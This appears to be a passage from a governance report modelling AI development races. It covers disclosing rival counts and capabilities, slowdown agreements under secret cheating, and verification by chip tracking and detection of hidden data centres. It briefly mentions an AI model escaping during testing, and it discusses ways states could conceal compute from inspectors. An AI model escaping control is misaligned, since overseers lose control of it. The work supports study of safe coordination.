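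If players do not know N, they use the average of the right-hand side over its possible values. Revealing N and concealing it give the same expected effort if H is a straight line, which happens only when f is proportional to a power of x. If H flattens as effort increases, a player responds more strongly to learning that it has few rivals than to learning that it has many, so revealing N raises expected effort. If H steepens, revealing N lowers expected effort. *The optimal disclosure policy in contests with stochastic entry* (Feng and Lu, 2016) also found that either full disclosure or none can produce the most effort.

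Revealing the number of developers may change effort only slightly. In the race with two or eight developers, it lowers effort by 1.6% if f(x) is ln(1 + x) and the prize is worth 10 units of effort, and raises effort by 1.9% if f(x) is eˣ − 1 and the prize is worth 1 unit. Both forms of f come from Jiao, but the percentages were calculated for this report.

The effect of revealing the number of rivals also depends on how the cost of effort changes as effort increases. In *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry*, Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2015) studied contests in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays. Revealing the number lowers total effort if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and raises it if each costs less. If scarce chips made additional computing power increasingly expensive, a monitor that wanted developers to push less hard would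 publish the number. Revealing it also lowers total effort when a rule limits how much each contestant can spend, according to Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019) in *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Bid Caps and Stochastic Entry*, so the monitor would publish it in that case too.

But if danger depends on the most advanced system, as in *Racing to Ruin*, the winning bid may be a better measure than total effort. Chen found in *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry* that revealing the number of rivals can change the expected winning bid even when it leaves total effort unchanged.

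### Learning more than the number

A monitor that counted developers would probably also learn something about each one. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that telling entrants both how many others have entered and how much each values the prize always lowers expected total investment when the competitors are individuals rather than groups. Entrants that value the prize less sometimes give up, and the one that values it most no longer has to guard against an equally keen rival.

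The result can reverse when groups compete and each group performs only as well as its best member. Members who know nothing about their colleagues hold back, hoping somebody else will do the work. If a monitor tells them about their own group but not the others, the keenest member knows it has to make the effort, and total investment rises. Telling all members about every group can raise or lower total investment. A government that shared information only among its own country's developers could therefore intensify a race between countries, if those developers were competing as a team.

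### People overreact to a single rival

Boosey and colleagues also tested disclosure in the laboratory. Half of the 216 students played the versions already described, in which entrants never learned how many others had entered. The other half played the same contests but learned the number before investing. The table again gives averages for the last 15 main rounds.

| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Entry | Investment, observed | Investment, predicted |
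|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Hidden | 48% | 44.56 | 19.94 |
| 6 points | Revealed | 57% | 35.43 | 19.94 |
| 48 points | Hidden | 36% | 28.94 | 20.50 |
| 48 points | Revealed | 37% | 45.66 | 20.50 |

In theory, disclosing the number of rivals should not have changed entry or average investment. However, when staying out earned 48 points, entrants who knew the number invested 58% more than those who did not. When staying out earned 6 points, disclosure increased entry, but the difference in investment was not statistically significant.

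Students who learned that they were alone invested nothing in 34 of 35 cases, almost exactly as theory predicts. Those who had given up a sure 48 points and then learned that they had one rival invested almost 70 points on average, although the equilibrium amount is 30. With an even chance of winning 120 points, they could expect to win back only 60. Boosey and colleagues suggest that people enjoy winning and also regret having given up a large sure payment, so they try hard to justify their choice. The extra spending against one or two known rivals exceeded what lone entrants saved.

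An AI developer that has turned down other profitable work to join the race might feel similar pressure. But these students' contest involved no trade-off with safety and no risk of disaster.

### Revealing the count when disaster is possible

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to compare disaster risk directly. The results from here to the discussion of capability are this report's own calculations. The average number of developers, λ, is again 2, and enmity, e, is 1. No developer knows its own capability or any other's.

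If the number of developers stays hidden, every developer chooses the safety level μ/(eλ), where μ is the capability weight. If a monitor reveals the number, a lone developer chooses complete safety, and each of N competing developers chooses μ/(eN). The next table shows how many percentage points each possible number of developers adds to the overall probability of disaster. Rounding makes two of the totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts.

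| Developers in the race | μ = 0.7, hidden | μ = 0.7, revealed | μ = 1.5, hidden | μ = 1.5, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.6 | 0 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Two | 17.6 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Three or more | 21.0 | 25.9 | 8.1 | 18.4 |
| Total | 56.2 | 43.4 | 21.6 | 25.2 |

Revealing the number of developers makes a lone developer safe but makes crowded races more dangerous. When μ is 0.7, developers that don't know the number choose a safety level of only 0.35. A lone developer therefore takes a 65% risk needlessly, while in a crowded race safety is already so low that disclosure can't reduce it much further. When μ is 1.5, developers that don't know the number choose 0.75, so disclosure reduces risk less in races with one developer and increases it more in races with three or more.

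Revealing the number of rivals and hiding it are equally risky when μ is about 1.32. At μ = 2, everyone is completely safe if the number is hidden, but revealing it creates a 14% risk. When μ is close to 0, the risk is 59% either way.

The answer also depends on what developers already know. The table below keeps μ at 1.5 and adds cases where developers know their own capability and cases where they are certain of one rival and expect one more on average.

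| What developers know | Count hidden | Count revealed |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities; may be alone | 22% | 25% |
| Own capability; may be alone | 15% | 35% |
| No capabilities; certain of one rival | 45% | 40% |
| Own capability; certain of one rival | 58% | 58% |

The largest difference is in the second row. The weakest developers, which are the most careful when they might be alone, take no precautions once they learn they have a rival. With e = 1 and λ = 2, disclosure raises the risk in this case for every μ up to 2.

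If developers are already certain they have at least one rival, they have no hope of being alone to lose when the total number is revealed. Revealing it then reduces the risk, or leaves the risk unchanged if developers know their own capability. The leading AI companies know about one another, so the last two rows describe them better than the first two.

### Silence can give the answer away

A monitor that prefers to keep the number of rivals secret may not be able to. Lim and Matros found that a contest organiser who wants players to put in effort, and who can decide whether to reveal the number of players after seeing it, always ends up revealing it. Jiao explains that players try harder when they have few rivals, so the organiser is tempted to announce a small field. Players therefore take silence to mean that the field is large.

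A monitor that wants safety is similarly tempted to tell a lone developer that it is alone. In the race with μ = 1.5 and no knowledge of capability, a lone developer that does not know it is alone runs a 25% risk, and telling it would remove that risk. But if the monitor always does so, every other developer can infer from not being told that it has at least one rival. These developers lower their safety from 0.75 to about 0.52, and the overall risk rises to 29%, worse than under either full secrecy or full disclosure. The monitor would then want to tell pairs of developers that there are only two of them, then groups of three, and so on until it had revealed every count.

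Jiao suggests that an organiser could keep its promise of secrecy by handing the contest to an independent party or by building a reputation over many contests. A monitor of AI developers could try either, but a reputation that takes many races to build would be little help if the first race might end in disaster.

A less precise announcement could work better. Suppose the monitor says only whether there are "three or fewer" developers or "four or more". In this example, developers who hear the first message all choose complete safety, and the overall risk falls to about 10%. A developer that knows it is alone has more than enough reason to choose complete safety, and it cannot be any safer than that. When the message groups lone developers with small groups, developers with one or two rivals think they might be alone, which gives them enough reason to choose complete safety too. But in Jiao's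 contests, a partial announcement never produces more effort than the better of full disclosure and full secrecy, because effort has no such upper limit.

The choice of three depends on μ. With μ = 0.7, the same announcement would give a risk of about 51%, compared with 43% under full disclosure. Developers would also have to believe the monitor. It can prove that a rival exists by finding it, but it can hardly rule out a fourth developer working in secret. A secret developer would know that the monitor had missed it, and could beat three completely careful rivals by being very slightly less careful.

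### When capability becomes public

Emery-Xu and colleagues asked what happens when two states learn about capability instead of number. Their model keeps Armstrong's score, capability minus safety, but the higher score does not always win. A state whose score is ahead by L wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mL)),

where e is again the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. By the text's calculation, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. Low values describe research in which luck matters a great deal. High values describe research in which both sides know what to do and the better-equipped one almost always finishes first.

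The paper compares three levels of knowledge. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the same safety level. If each knows only its own, stronger states are more careful. If both capabilities are public, states that are nearly level cut safety to get ahead, while states that are far apart have less need to.

A race is never more dangerous when neither team knows any capabilities than when each knows only its own. Whether a monitor should make both capabilities public depends on m, which measures how decisive small leads are. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive, and in the paper's illustration the order changes at m = 6. Even if the higher score always wins and enmity is 0.5, public information is more dangerous only if μ is above about 1.67, according to this report's calculation from Armstrong's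 formulas.

Luck changes the order because it weakens the temptation to cut safety, and this effect is strongest for states that are almost level. When capabilities are public, those states know they are level, so more luck makes them much more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks hoping their rival is weak too. More luck changes the weak states' choices less, and it also lets careless states win more often.

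For AI, the value of m depends on how much a small lead is worth, which is still unresolved. If AI that improves AI can turn a few weeks' advantage into permanent dominance, m is high, and news that two developers are level is dangerous. If followers can copy the leader and catch up, a small lead matters less and the same news may do little harm. The leading American companies were almost level on Epoch's public index in October 2026, so nobody could hide that from them now, although the capabilities of their unreleased models could still be hidden.

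Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system adds to the danger. This makes all three cases riskier, because each state is less responsible for the result. With e = 1 and no knowledge of capability, if winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, states choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's system mattered, unless the cap on safety is binding.

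Historical examples point both ways. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. Sputnik showed that the Soviets were ahead, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy avoided a race with its rivals. But Soviet secrecy let Americans imagine that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles when it had four. These few cases cannot show which effect is usually larger, especially since the South African example depends on guessing what its neighbours would have done.

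### Warnings that speed up a rival

A developer can reveal its progress without meaning to. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help others repair their systems. Competitors also learned that Anthropic had such a model. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

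*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and can either publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would harm everyone. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up, even though the warning does not describe the laboratory's progress. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

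In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if it believes the laboratory giving the warning is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that a laboratory giving a warning would be less than 60% likely to be advanced. In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

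A regulator might try to encourage warnings by paying for them. The table shows the effect of larger rewards. The shares of findings reported are this report's calculations for the first two rows. The 3.6% accident probability without warnings is also this report's calculation.

| Reward for reporting | Dangerous findings reported | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident probability |
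|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 11% | −0.020 points |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 points |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 points |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 points |

Up to a point, rewards produce warnings that do more good than harm. Larger rewards produce more warnings but also make the rival speed up more often, and eventually the warnings increase the overall risk. A regulator might not notice the race getting faster, because the published warnings would look much the same. In the first three rows, the chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced stays at 60%.

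In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if the laboratory gets no reward for them. The laboratory shares the harm from an accident and must pay for the warning, so it warns only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the faster race endangers other people, or if the laboratory gains from the publicity, as the charge of marketing implies.

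Adding a confidential channel reduces the probability of an accident more than public warnings alone. Suppose that laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival knowing, that these reports are two-thirds as useful as public warnings, and that the reward is 3.25 for either kind. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and the reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 points to 0.159. The confidential channel alone would give a reduction of 0.125 points, by the text's calculation. Some advanced laboratories move to the confidential channel, while less advanced ones, which have less to fear from a faster rival, keep warning the public.

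There is little evidence for the mechanism outside the model. OpenAI expanded its programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's announcement, but it had started that programme in February, and Ding notes that we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed its plans. Anthropic had also published test results, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone. There is clearer evidence that companies respond to such news. OpenAI says it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

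Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead. Similarly, in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states relax when they are far apart in capability.

### What to publish, and to whom

For companies that already know they have serious rivals, publishing the number is a reasonable default. In the calculations, it lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, and it can correct exaggerated fears. Suppose developers believe that the average number of rivals is four when it is two. With μ = 1.5 and no knowledge of capability, revealing the count lowers the risk from 54% to 25%. Even if developers know their own capability, the case in which disclosure otherwise does the most harm, revealing the count lowers the risk from 47% to 35%.

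Keeping the number of rivals secret is safer when developers may have no rivals, have a roughly accurate idea of the average number and know their own strength. A secret state programme might have no rivals and know its own strength, but the history of the German bomb and the missile gap gives little reason to expect its idea of the average to be accurate. An intelligence agency that found no foreign programme would often do better to tell its own government, especially if fear was making that government rush.

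Information about a specific danger should go first to the people who can reduce it, through a channel that rivals cannot see. If too many people need to act for a confidential warning to work, the warning should be public. Any reward should be the same for confidential and public warnings, so that a laboratory does not have to give up money to keep its progress private.

Information about capability is the hardest to handle. Revealing a wide gap between rivals is safer than revealing a near tie, at least when a small lead is decisive. But if a monitor published only the wide gaps, people could infer a near tie whenever it published nothing. It would therefore have to commit to publishing all the results or none before seeing them.

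## Can an agreement to slow down hold when members can cheat in secret?

Members of an agreement to slow down can know who signed it without knowing who is complying. A company could release products on the agreed schedule while secretly developing models faster than the agreement allows. Whether the agreement lasts depends on how dangerous the members think racing is and how soon they would discover a breach.

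### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, they can restart after stopping. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap between that firm's AI and safety research widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

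Firms that pace themselves develop at the speed of safety research and run no risk, while firms that race develop at full speed and earn more until a disaster happens. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the safety threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does.

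| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

These results are for firms whose choices depend only on where the two firms and safety research currently stand.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace themselves. Racing adds 1 − g to each firm's speed. A firm's own extra progress raises its profit growth by (1 − g)α, and its rival's lowers it by (1 − g)β. If the hazard is smaller than the difference, (1 − g)(α − β), both firms are better off racing. No promise can then hold them back, because a firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does.

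The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it slows down, so β does not affect its choice. Once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to slow down, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

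Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer pacing. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead in exchange for a short period of safety, so each slows down only if it expects the other to.

Suppose that α is 80% a year, β is 50% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. By the text's calculation, the cutoffs are then 15% and 40% a year. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, they would fall to 6% and 16%. At a constant hazard of 20% a year, either outcome is possible in the first case, but only pacing would be possible in the second. Firms give up less speed by pacing when safety research moves faster.

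In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits while the firm that is behind races until it catches up, so the leader loses its lead. If safety research is too far behind AI, the leader refuses to wait, because it would give up growth while its existing systems stayed dangerous. In this model, an agreement is therefore easier to reach before AI gets far ahead of safety research.

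### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. They add a detection lag, L, between when a firm develops a model and when it releases the model and its rival sees it. Each firm paces itself as long as what it sees suggests that the other is doing the same, and races if it sees a breach. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then stop the lead from growing by racing too, but cannot remove it.

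If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, since both firms would rather race. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because cheating would not benefit a firm even if its rival never responded. Between the cutoffs, pacing can hold only if the lag does not exceed a critical value.

The critical lag is easy to work out when the hazard is a constant h above the safety threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount later profits, and define

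a = r − α + βg + h, b = r − α + β + h, and c = r − g(α − β).

In multiples of a firm's current annual profit, pacing forever is worth 1/c, and cheating is worth

1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b).

The critical lag is the lag at which the two are equal. The table continues the example with safety research at half speed and a discount rate of 40% a year. Its figures are again the text's own calculations.

| Hazard of racing, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
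|---|---|
| 15% or less | None |
| 16% | 2 months |
| 20% | 10 months |
| 25% | 21 months |
| 30% | 3 years |
| 35% | 5 years |
| 40% or more | Any |

Firms need little monitoring if they think racing is very dangerous, but those that see only moderate danger need to learn of a breach within months. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement hold as much as faster inspections would.

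Quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Two firms that start level may still race whatever the detection lag, even when the hazard is high, because a firm that slows down alone does not reduce the danger. The model also assumes that each firm knows the other wants to maximise profit, and that new AI models create danger only once they are released, which leaves out the risk that one escapes during testing.

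Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting independent evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal work. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

### The time left to respond

An agreement that works at first may fail later, even if nobody's capabilities have changed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development for 36 months while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. One country is six months behind the other. If the trailing country cheated, it would advance by doing its own research and copying the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month.

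A follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it first paused honestly for 12 months, it would need only 8.6 months, and after 24 months only 5.7, because it would have more computing power. The leader would have that much time to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

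Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Suppose that monitors discover cheating at a rate of m per month, and that the other country has w months to respond. The cheat escapes discovery in that time with probability e^(−mw). Otherwise, both countries race. Cheating does not pay if

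3.2e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The chance of discovery in time must therefore be at least 32%.

Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. The agreement otherwise gives each country 1.5 more than a race would, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement holds only if mw is at least 0.383, where w is the follower's catch-up time in months. At the highest acceptable m, w must be at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and the agreement cannot be sustained after that.

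| Version of the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

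Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. With cheaper monitoring, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months, because after that too little time remains for a cheating country to catch up before the pause ends.

These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrank too, the agreement in the main example might last only until month 12.4. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish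 first.

The payoffs also reflect less danger than the scenario Gan based the simulation on. With that scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the victim of a breach would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not believable.

The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. Response time shrinks because computing power grows during the pause, so a deal that also froze each country's stock of chips would prevent this.

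A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government from cheating if it weighs the odds as the model assumes. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% at the start of the pause would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, by the text's calculation.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to check what declared chips are doing, track new chips from the factory and find any that a member had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these checks to fail as a breach requires less computing power.

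Inspectors could start counting declared chips almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, because several small ones can now train one model together and only a few factories make advanced chips. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research first. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

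A device attached to each AI chip could monitor its use between inspectors' visits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a processor that would report how a chip is used and could enforce limits on it. Rival countries might each suspect the other of building in a secret weakness, so they could design the device together or each supply a separate part. Inspectors would then take apart some of the finished devices. If they took apart one in every thousand and a cheat had altered a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device.

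Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining such devices with separate sensors, taps on the cables between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But they expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, although nobody knows how well they would work on loyal staff.

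Any agreement would start with large gaps in the records of who owns advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world has 20.2 million of these chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the chips that have no named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

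### Looking for hidden projects

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. Inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

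A site at the 10-megawatt limit would be a serious breach. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier for smuggled chips, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing power than that to train.

Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a network of hidden sites with as few as 16 H100s each. A site that size would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and would run day and night. Few businesses use power that steadily. Among 796 measured buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had similarly steady demand. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already searched for hidden users of about this size. By comparing the power entering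 and leaving parts of its network, it cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80%.

A cheat could also hide its chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger business, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding at least one site in the network would take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. The method requires data from the power grid and does not cover sites that generate their own electricity. A foreign government running a secret project might refuse to share its grid data or falsify it.

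Parshall aims for a 95% chance of finding a site within two years, but the leader in Gan's model has a year or less to respond. If the monthly chance of finding a still-hidden site stayed constant, the chance of finding it within 6.9 months would be 58%, by this report's calculation. A 58% chance would be enough to deter cheating in Gan's example if the countries could afford it, but a cheat would still succeed 42% of the time.

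Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a hidden data centre more likely to be underground or disguised on land than underwater. They find that power and cooling would be manageable for 100,000 H100s underwater, but repairs would be very difficult. Even on land, Meta's training run on 16,384 chips was interrupted about once every three hours. Heat sensors would probably miss an underwater site in operation, and microphones would do only slightly better. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables.

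People may reveal cheating that technical monitoring misses. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check for banned research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer asylum to their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10–30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

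Secret research is harder to find than secret training. According to Scher, researchers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher also expects AI systems to do more of the research, and a project with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers.

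### When inspections threaten security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that states often cannot verify an agreement safely, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn things that would help an enemy attack it. A state may therefore prefer an arms race to an agreement that exposes its weaknesses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes Vaynman and Volpe's argument that this problem is worse when military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, because inspectors then have to look more closely. AI is such a technology, since a data centre that trains a banned model may look much like one that serves customers. Inspecting its computers closely could expose military secrets or valuable software.

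Inspectors might be able to check compliance without seeing members' secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre, which would record a short digital fingerprint of the data. An inspector could later demand the data behind a fingerprint, and a secure facility would check it without revealing it. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Similarly, Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and show inspectors only the evidence of a breach.

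These methods protect secrets at declared sites but not during a search for undeclared ones. To find a hidden data centre, inspectors might need a country's electricity records or access to a military base. A government with nothing to hide about AI could still have good reasons to refuse. Tracking chips from the factory would reduce the need for such searches, but only for chips made after the agreement began.

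*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but makes an exception for superintelligence. It argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, so an agreement could succeed even if verification exposed more than states would normally accept. This argument works only if governments share this view of the danger.

Gan's model leaves out the harm that inspections can do to a country's security. Suppose inspections expose secrets, and each country loses a fifth of what it gains from the agreement as a result, whether or not anyone cheats. Each country would then spend less on monitoring, and the agreement could hold only until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss exceeded about 43% of the gain, neither country would agree to pause. Both results are this report's own calculations.

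## Can an agreement to slow down hold when there may be unknown outsiders?

Even if every member of an agreement complies, an outsider could finish first. The members might also abandon the agreement merely because they suspect that outsiders exist. Inspecting the members more closely would not help with either problem. Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are this report's own.

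### How many outsiders can an agreement survive?

Suppose the number of outsiders is Poisson with mean λ, and each has a probability q of finishing powerful AI before the agreement ends. As with reckless rivals, the chance that none finishes is e^(−λq), where λq is the average number that finish. Restraint is worth R to a member if no outsider finishes and nothing if one does, while racing is worth D. Members hold back if

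R × e^(−λq) > D, that is, λq < ln(R/D).

If R is 1 and D is 0.6, the limit on λq is about 0.51, which means members accept up to a 40% chance that an outsider finishes. If q is one in four, they can tolerate about two outsiders on average. If members considered racing more dangerous and D were only 0.3, the limit would be 1.2.

A longer agreement raises q because it gives outsiders more time. More entrants raise λ, and easier training is already increasing the number of possible entrants. The table assumes that each outsider finishes at a rate of 2% a month and keeps R at 1 and D at 0.6.

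| Outsiders expected at the start | Longest agreement, no new outsiders | Longest agreement, one new outsider every 20 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit | 26.8 months |
| 1 | 35.7 months | 20.2 months |
| 2 | 14.7 months | 12.4 months |
| 4 | 6.8 months | 6.5 months |

If there are 0.5 outsiders on average and no new ones can enter, the agreement can last forever, because there is a 61% chance that no outsider exists. If new outsiders can enter, the agreement can't last forever.

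Members cannot solve the problem just by agreeing to shorter delays, because a shorter delay also adds less safety. An outsider in this example has only a 5.8% chance of finishing within three months. But if a three-month delay made the outcome just 5% better than racing, members would hold back only if they expected fewer than 0.84 outsiders.

Better detection lowers λ if members can stop the outsiders they find. If λ is 2 and q is one half, members would have to find and stop about half of the outsiders for holding back to be safe enough. If they could find outsiders but not stop them, a search would help only when it found none. A search that finds half of all outsiders on average would find none 37% of the time. Holding back would then be safe enough, but the rest of the time the members would race.

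Uncertainty about λq, the average number of outsiders that finish, can help an agreement hold. If members know that λq is 0.6, the chance that no outsider finishes is 55%, and they race. If they think λq is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, which also averages 0.6, the chance rises to 65%, and they hold back. But members that planned for the worst case, a λq of 1.2, would put the chance at 30% and race.

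The condition also assumes that outsiders do not affect the value of racing. If half of the outsiders that finish during the agreement would have beaten the members even in an open race, the limit on λq doubles to 1.02, because members have less reason to abandon restraint over a rival that would win anyway.

### When larger groups make cooperation easier, and when they don't

Some outsiders might hold back if they expected everyone else to. Each developer's choice then depends on how many others it thinks there are and what it expects them to do. De Sinopoli and colleagues study two such games and find that a larger expected number of players has opposite effects in the two.

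Their online platform is an example of a stag hunt, a game in which a risky action succeeds if enough others also take it. Another example is a protest where demonstrators decide whether to riot. The rioters win if enough people join in, and otherwise the police arrest them. A few activists always riot, and the others join them if they expect a large enough crowd. A bigger crowd makes people more willing to riot because it is likely to contain more rioters.

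The other game is a prisoner's dilemma based on American racketeering trials. A prosecutor privately offers each suspect the choice to confess or deny the crime. A suspect who confesses gets a payoff of 0. If all of them deny it, each gets 1, but if anyone confesses, those who denied it get −5. The suspects do not know how many of them received the offer. When they expect a large group, they all confess, because a single confession is enough to penalize everyone who denied the crime.

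A cooperative player in the stag hunt needs enough others to join, while one in the prisoner's dilemma needs nobody to defect. An agreement to slow down resembles the prisoner's dilemma if a single developer can ruin it by building powerful AI.

The same method gives a limit for AI. Suppose that one developer in seven always races, one in seven always holds back, and the rest can choose. Holding back is worth 1 if nobody races and 0 otherwise, while racing is worth 0.6. If everyone knows the average number of developers, n, restraint is an equilibrium as long as n is below about 3.6, which puts the average number of committed racers, n/7, below 0.51, the same limit as before. But if n is above about 0.6, there is also an equilibrium in which every developer with a choice races.

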